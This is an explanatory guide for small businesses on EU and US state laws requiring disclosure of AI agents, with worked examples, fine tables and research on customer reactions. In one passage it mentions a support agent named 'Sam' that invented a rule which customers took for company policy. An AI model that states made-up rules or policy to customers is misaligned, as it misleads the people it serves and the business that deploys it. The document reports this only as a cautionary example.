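For ordinary replies to customers, the guidelines require AI outputs to have been "properly reviewed" but do not define the phrase. A regulator could well borrow the stricter explanation. Suppose a restaurant owner gets a draft reply to a complaint about slow service. If she checks Friday's rota, deletes a claim that two waiters were ill and posts the rest, she has reviewed it by any standard. If she approves forty drafts in five minutes, she has spent less than eight seconds on each and can't have checked many facts, so approval fatigue becomes a legal problem as well as a practical one.

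A tool that posts a reply after a delay unless the owner objects is easier to classify. The owner could have reviewed the reply, but nobody did, so it should carry the same notice as any other auto-posted reply.

The vendor is responsible for the notice but cannot see how carefully the owner reads each draft. A sensible design would add the AI signature to every draft and let the owner remove it only after confirming that she has checked the facts. A log of her edits would help show that she did.

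### Invisible marks in AI text

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make available a way to detect the mark. Customers can't see it, so it does not tell them that they are talking to AI, and a visible notice does not replace the mark.

If the owner approves an AI-written reply, the customer may not need a notice, but the vendor still has to mark the text. No mark is necessary for standard editing, such as when the owner writes a reply herself and the software corrects her grammar or translates it. This exception doesn't cover changes to the meaning or style.

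Marking a short reply is technically difficult. The mark can be stored in a file's metadata, the information kept alongside the text, but metadata usually disappears when somebody pastes the words into a review site. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but does not require them to.

A watermark in the wording itself can survive copying. In one common method, the model slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern, and a detector counts them. Suppose that 50% of the words in human writing happen to fit the pattern, compared with 70% in watermarked text:

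| Length of text | Expected in human text | Expected in watermarked text | Chance that human text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 15 | 21 | About 2% |
| 300 words | 150 | 210 | Almost zero |

The detector works well on a long article, but it would wrongly flag about one in fifty human-written review replies of 30 words. A vendor could instead log what its system writes and let people check a text against the log, since the Act's preamble mentions logging as one technique. The Act requires only what is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art, so nobody yet knows how well a regulator will expect the marks on short replies to work.

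The provider of a phone agent may not have to mark its live speech if marking is not technically feasible, the caller knows that the speech is AI-generated, and nobody records or stores it. Many phone agents keep recordings, which would rule out this exception.

Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark content, while newer ones had to comply from the start. The visible notice was required from 2 August, even for an agent that a shop had used for years. Businesses do not have to mark replies that their systems generated before that date.

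An owner who built her own agent has to mark its output herself. She can use a mark supplied by the maker of the underlying model, but she must still show that it meets the requirements. For most small firms, this is a good reason to rent an agent from a vendor that accepts the provider's role.

She can also ask whether the vendor has signed the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, found the code adequate on 9 July 2026, a day after the Commission gave its opinion. Companies can then use the code to show they comply with the rules on marking and labelling. The code is voluntary and does not cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, so signing it is little evidence that a vendor's chat window has a proper notice.

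### Fines and enforcement

A large company that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is *lower*. This makes an enormous difference:

| Business | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florist who built her own agent | €200,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
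| Small vendor | €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| Large vendor | €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |

These are maximums. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and whether the business cooperated, as well as a small firm's economic viability. Any fine for a florist who forgot the notice for a week and added it when a customer complained should be far below the €6,000 limit.

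National market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's own AI Office handles certain systems, including those where one company provides both the AI model and the product built on it, and those that are part of a very large online platform. A complaint about an agent built into a social network could therefore go to a different authority from one about a small vendor's phone agent.

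Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have lost no money. A competitor could test a shop's chat window much as someone tested Aesthetify's chatbot. It is unclear whether any authority has yet fined a business under Article 50, or how much attention authorities will give to small firms.

An owner can prepare for a complaint by keeping a dated screenshot of the notice in each channel, a recording of the phone greeting, and the vendor's confirmation that it is the provider. She should retake the screenshots whenever the vendor updates the software, because an update could move or remove the notice.

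## Telling people they are dealing with AI: US state laws

The United States has no general federal law like the EU's Article 50, so an American business's duty to disclose AI depends mainly on where its customers are. Maine, Utah, New Jersey and California have laws that can apply to an ordinary shop or tradesman.

Failing to tell customers that an agent is AI carries some risk in the other states too. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that the federal ban on deceptive practices can require a notice if customers would not expect a chatbot and knowing about it would affect what they buy or do. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that state attorneys general could bring similar claims under general consumer law, though the firm doubts the merits of such claims.

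### Four ways to write the rule

| State | When the business must disclose | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | A reasonable consumer could think the agent is human | Not specified | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Utah | The customer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | When asked, or at the start if high-risk | Up to $2,500 per violation |
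| New Jersey | The agent sells or advertises merchandise or real estate | At the outset | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
| California | The business intends to deceive customers to make a sale | Not specified | Up to $2,500 per violation, under a separate law |

None of the four exempts small firms.

**Maine** has the broadest rule. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers speech as well as text and requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the customer is not dealing with a human. The Maine Legislature's *Injunction; procedures* normally requires the Attorney General to give a business ten days' notice and a chance to talk before suing. The penalty applies only to intentional violations, so an owner whose notice disappeared in a software update has a reasonable defence against the penalty.

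DLA Piper notes that plaintiffs in Maine don't have to prove that anyone was misled or harmed. That helps the state, but customers who sue for themselves must have lost money or property, according to the Maine Legislature's *Private remedies*. They must also send a written demand 30 days before suing for damages. If they win, the business pays their reasonable legal fees, however small the claim. An owner who receives a demand should consider making a fair written offer quickly, because a customer who rejects it and wins no more than that in court can't recover legal fees incurred after the rejection.

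**Utah** mostly requires businesses to disclose AI only when a customer asks. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the customer must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether a human or AI is answering. People in licensed occupations must disclose AI without being asked if an interaction is high-risk, which includes collecting health or financial data and giving personalised medical, legal or financial advice. They must do so aloud at the start of a spoken conversation and in writing before a written one.

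Utah also offers a safe harbour, under which the state cannot take action over a missing disclosure if the agent clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the law. Like California's AB 316, the law stops businesses from blaming the software, in this case for breaches of consumer law.

**New Jersey** requires the notice at the start, whether or not anyone asks. An earlier draft from the New Jersey Legislature applied only to businesses that set out to deceive, but legislators struck that out. New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) therefore covers an owner who simply forgot. Its penalties are fixed amounts, not maximums, and the state collects them through the courts. The act doesn't explain whether each customer counts as a separate offence. If a court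 decided that ten customers did, the total would be:

$2,500 + $5,000 + (8 × $10,000) = $87,500

**California** has the narrowest rule. Its *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if a business intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the message's content and encourage a purchase. The section sets no penalty, so prosecutors would probably use the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A customer who lost money could seek repayment under the same law.

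A California bill, AB 410, would have removed much of the difficulty of proving intent. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to identify themselves before an interaction and answer truthfully when asked. It stalled in committee in August 2025.

### Katie answers the plumber's texts

Suppose a plumber in Maine looks after holiday homes, so many of his customers live in other states for most of the year. His AI agent answers their texts as "Katie" and never mentions that it is AI. Four customers write in the same week.

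A customer in Portland, Maine, asks a plumber to clear a blocked drain, and the plumber's AI agent replies that it can squeeze her in on Tuesday. Most people would assume the reply came from a human office assistant, so the plumber has broken Maine's law by not telling her that she is dealing with AI.

**A customer in Salt Lake City, Utah**, asks about frozen pipes late at night and adds, "Do you ever sleep, Katie?" That question is probably not clear enough to require the agent to say it is AI. If he asks "Are you a real person?", it must. The stricter rule for licensed occupations probably doesn't apply, because the plumber works in Maine and needs no Utah licence. A Utah plumber does need one, and if his agent takes a card number by text, the state could treat that as collecting financial data.

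**A customer in Newark, New Jersey**, needs a new water heater, and the agent recommends one and quotes a price. A water heater is merchandise, so the first message should have told her she was dealing with a bot. If she had asked only for a repair, the duty to disclose would be less clear, because the act does not define merchandise. New Jersey's consumer fraud law counts services as merchandise, and a court might borrow that definition.

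The plumber has two other arguments in New Jersey. The act covers bots that operate on a public-facing website or app, and an ordinary text message may not qualify. It also defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not directly generated by a live natural person". If he writes a third of the texts himself, the account may fall outside that definition. But writing a notice would cost less than making either argument in court.

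A customer in San Diego asks whether to replace an old pump, and the plumber's agent advises her to buy a new one. Giving the agent a friendly name probably does not, by itself, break California's law. The case against the plumber would be much stronger if he had told the agent to write "I've fitted dozens of these myself", because he would then be using a fictional person's experience to sell a pump.

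One opening message would satisfy all four laws:

> Hi, I'm Katie, the AI assistant for Harbor Plumbing. I'm not a person, but I can book a visit or ask Joe to call you.

"AI assistant" is one of the descriptions Utah accepts, and "not a person" matches Maine's wording. The message comes at the outset, as New Jersey requires, and is plain enough for California. To qualify for Utah's safe harbour, the plumber should also sign every later text "Katie (AI)".

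### Human names and personas

None of the four laws bans a human name. Under Maine's law, the need for a notice depends on whether the whole exchange could mislead a customer, so a stock photograph of a smiling receptionist or a false "Katie is typing" pause makes a notice more necessary. A human name can make an agent convincing even without a photograph, as it did when customers mistook a rule invented by Cursor's "Sam" for company policy.

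A human persona can also backfire with angry customers. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic et al., 2022), which drew on a telecom company's chats and several experiments, found that customers who were already angry were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed more human, because they expected it to do more for them. An owner who likes the name Katie can keep it for bookings, but for complaints, a plain label such as "AI assistant" and an offer to put the customer in touch with her would work better.

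### AI voices on the phone

The strictest telephone rules apply to calls the business makes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A business generally needs people's consent before it calls them with such a voice. People called without consent can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A plumber whose agent called 200 former customers about a boiler check without their consent could owe at least $100,000. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, courts don't have to follow the Commission's reading of the act, but few owners would want to pay to litigate the question.

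An AI receptionist that only answers incoming calls is outside this rule. But many also return missed calls or make reminder calls, so an owner should check whether hers does and how it records consent.

Maine's notice rule covers incoming calls as well. New Jersey's and California's bot laws probably do not, because they apply online. Under a separate California rule, automatically dialled calls that play a recorded message have had to disclose any AI-generated voice in the opening announcement since 2025. California also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. The plumber can cover both disclosure and recording in one greeting: "This is Katie, an AI assistant for Harbor Plumbing, and we record our calls."

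### Whether a public reply to a review is covered

DLA Piper thinks these state laws apply only to one-to-one interactions between chatbots and consumers. But it was contrasting those interactions with traditional advertising, and a reply to a review falls between the two because it answers one customer where everyone else can read it.

Maine's law is the most likely to apply to an auto-posted reply, because it covers "any other computer technology" as well as chatbots. If the plumber's agent replies to a complaint and signs as Katie, the reviewer could reasonably think a person has read her complaint. The plumber could argue that thanking or apologising to a customer after a job is not trade, but this is difficult to argue if the reply invites her to book again.

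New Jersey's law can cover a public reply, because its definition of a bot mentions an account's posts and its definition of "online" includes social networks. But the reply must be connected with selling or advertising merchandise or real estate. "Thank you, Tom" probably needs no notice, but adding "and our new water heaters are 10% off" probably makes one necessary. California's law could also apply to a reply, but the state would have to prove intent to deceive. Utah would normally require disclosure only if the reviewer asked whether AI had answered, perhaps by editing the review.

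These laws apply less clearly if the owner reads and approves each reply. Utah's definition of generative AI covers systems that work with "limited or no human oversight", so careful approval may take a reply outside it. Maine's rule is also harder to apply, because the customer is dealing with a person who used software to write. But the owner should sign with her own name or the shop's, because if she approves a reply signed by an invented person, she approves a false statement about who wrote it.

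For auto-posted replies, "Posted by Harbor Plumbing's AI assistant" is the sensible signature, as it probably is under the EU rule.

### Colorado and the laws of 2026

Colorado passed two relevant laws in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to help make important decisions, such as those about housing, jobs, loans, insurance and health care, must tell people they are using it. The law excludes routine scheduling and customer service triage. It also excludes most software that answers questions, if nobody intends it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use.

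The florist and the plumber therefore have little to do under this law. A small property manager in Denver is probably exempt if her agent only answers questions about a flat. If it also rejects applicants whose income is too low, she must give notice beforehand and explain the decision and the agent's part in it within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

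The other law covers AI systems that primarily simulate conversation with the public. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026) explains that, from the same date, their operators must disclose the AI repeatedly and whenever a user asks. An April version of the bill, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), excluded tools used mainly for customer service, ordering and payments. The official summary of the final act doesn't mention that exclusion, so an owner with customers in Colorado should check the final definition or use the notice from the plumber's example.

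Colorado was still drafting rules for both laws in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the Attorney General plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The Chamber fairly objects that this promise isn't binding, but a small shop with a visible notice is an unlikely first target.

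Many other states have passed chatbot laws. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026) counted 11 by June, including Colorado. They typically require disclosure, procedures for conversations about self-harm and extra protection for children. Many target companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Washington's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, excludes systems that businesses use only for customer service, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Illinois considered a notice rule specifically for customer service AI, but Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the bill as failed.

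An owner can still bring her agent closer to the rules for AI companions by making it too friendly. According to Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, New York's definition of a companion involves remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A salon's agent that remembers a client's divorce and asks how she is coping has started to do all three. New York's penalties can reach $15,000 a day. The salon may qualify for a customer service exemption, but its case is stronger if the agent talks only about hair.

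A rented agent may have such features without the owner knowing. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says that companies using a vendor's chatbot may have limited knowledge of its design and limited control over it. Before switching the agent on, the owner should ask the vendor whether the agent remembers personal details and how to turn that off.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

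Some owners may hope that the federal government will override these rules. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes a federal lawsuit against Colorado's original act, which the state agreed not to enforce while its replacement was pending.

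An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in late November that Colorado's replacement law was still due to take effect on 1 January. Even if Congress overrode the state AI laws, the federal ban on deceptive practices would remain. A one-line notice costs almost nothing to keep, so an owner gains very little by waiting to see whether the state laws survive.

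### What disclosure does to customers

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the most famous experiment on disclosure, studied more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company who received sales calls about loans. A chatbot that didn't say it was a chatbot sold as well as experienced staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the same chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers became curt and thought it knew less and cared less.

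That result has little relevance now. The calls followed a rigid script, and the customers had not asked for them, whereas someone who texts a plumber about a leak has made contact first and wants an appointment. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. Disclosing the chatbot later in the call also reduced the loss, but New Jersey's law and Utah's safe harbour require the notice at the start.

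More recent work still finds that disclosing the use of AI reduces trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people or organisations disclosed that they had used AI for tasks such as writing and analysis. Trust consistently fell, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. These experiments concerned people who used AI in their work, so they apply more closely to a review reply that the owner approved than to an agent that answers by itself.

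The label matters most when a complaining customer wants sympathy. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, showed 6,282 participants AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. Participants found the replies more supportive when they were labeled as written by a human. Replies with a human label lost some of their effect if participants suspected that AI had helped. A florist who hides her use of an AI agent can't count on the full benefit of seeming human, because some customers will guess that she uses one.

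Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, found that telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot made them trust it less with important services and made them less likely to stay with the company. When the chatbot could not solve the problem, however, disclosure made them more likely to stay, perhaps because people forgive a machine for not understanding something they would expect an employee to know.

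There is less evidence on sales. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools at a large online retailer. The biggest gain, a 16.3% rise in sales, came from a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. The study did not isolate the effect of disclosure. Gains depended on how much the AI added to what the company already did. For a plumber who misses half his evening messages, the realistic alternative to a disclosed agent is often no reply.

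### Whether hiding the agent pays

The case against disclosure is strongest for small firms. Customers often choose a local plumber or florist because they expect to deal with a person, and some may go to a competitor if told they are dealing with AI. A large company can offer a staffed phone line to anyone who dislikes AI, but a sole trader may be too busy with a job to answer the phone.

The reply is that customers who discover the truth will cost the business more. Suppose 100 people text the plumber each month, 30 of them book, and each booking earns him $120. If a notice puts off one booking in ten, he loses three bookings, or $360. Suppose that being found out would cost him $5,000 in lost work, bad reviews and legal advice. Hiding the agent then loses money on average if the chance of discovery in a month is above:

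$360 ÷ $5,000 = 7.2%

With 100 customers a month, he passes that point if each has about a one in 1,300 chance of finding out and making trouble.

The answer depends heavily on how many customers the notice puts off. If it cost him 80% of his bookings, as in the Chinese experiment, he would lose $2,880 a month, and hiding the agent would be more profitable unless the chance of discovery was above about 58%. There is little reason to expect a loss that large from customers who contacted him first. He can check by adding the notice and comparing the share of enquiries that become bookings in the two months before and after, allowing for the season.

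Hiding the agent is illegal in Maine, so this calculation cannot justify it there. The law also removes part of the small firm's disadvantage, because an honest plumber no longer loses work to a rival who can legally pass an agent off as a person.

He can reduce the loss further by making the notice useful. "I'm an AI assistant" on its own gives a customer a reason to leave. She is more likely to stay if the same message offers a booking now or a call from Joe before six, provided that Joe does call.
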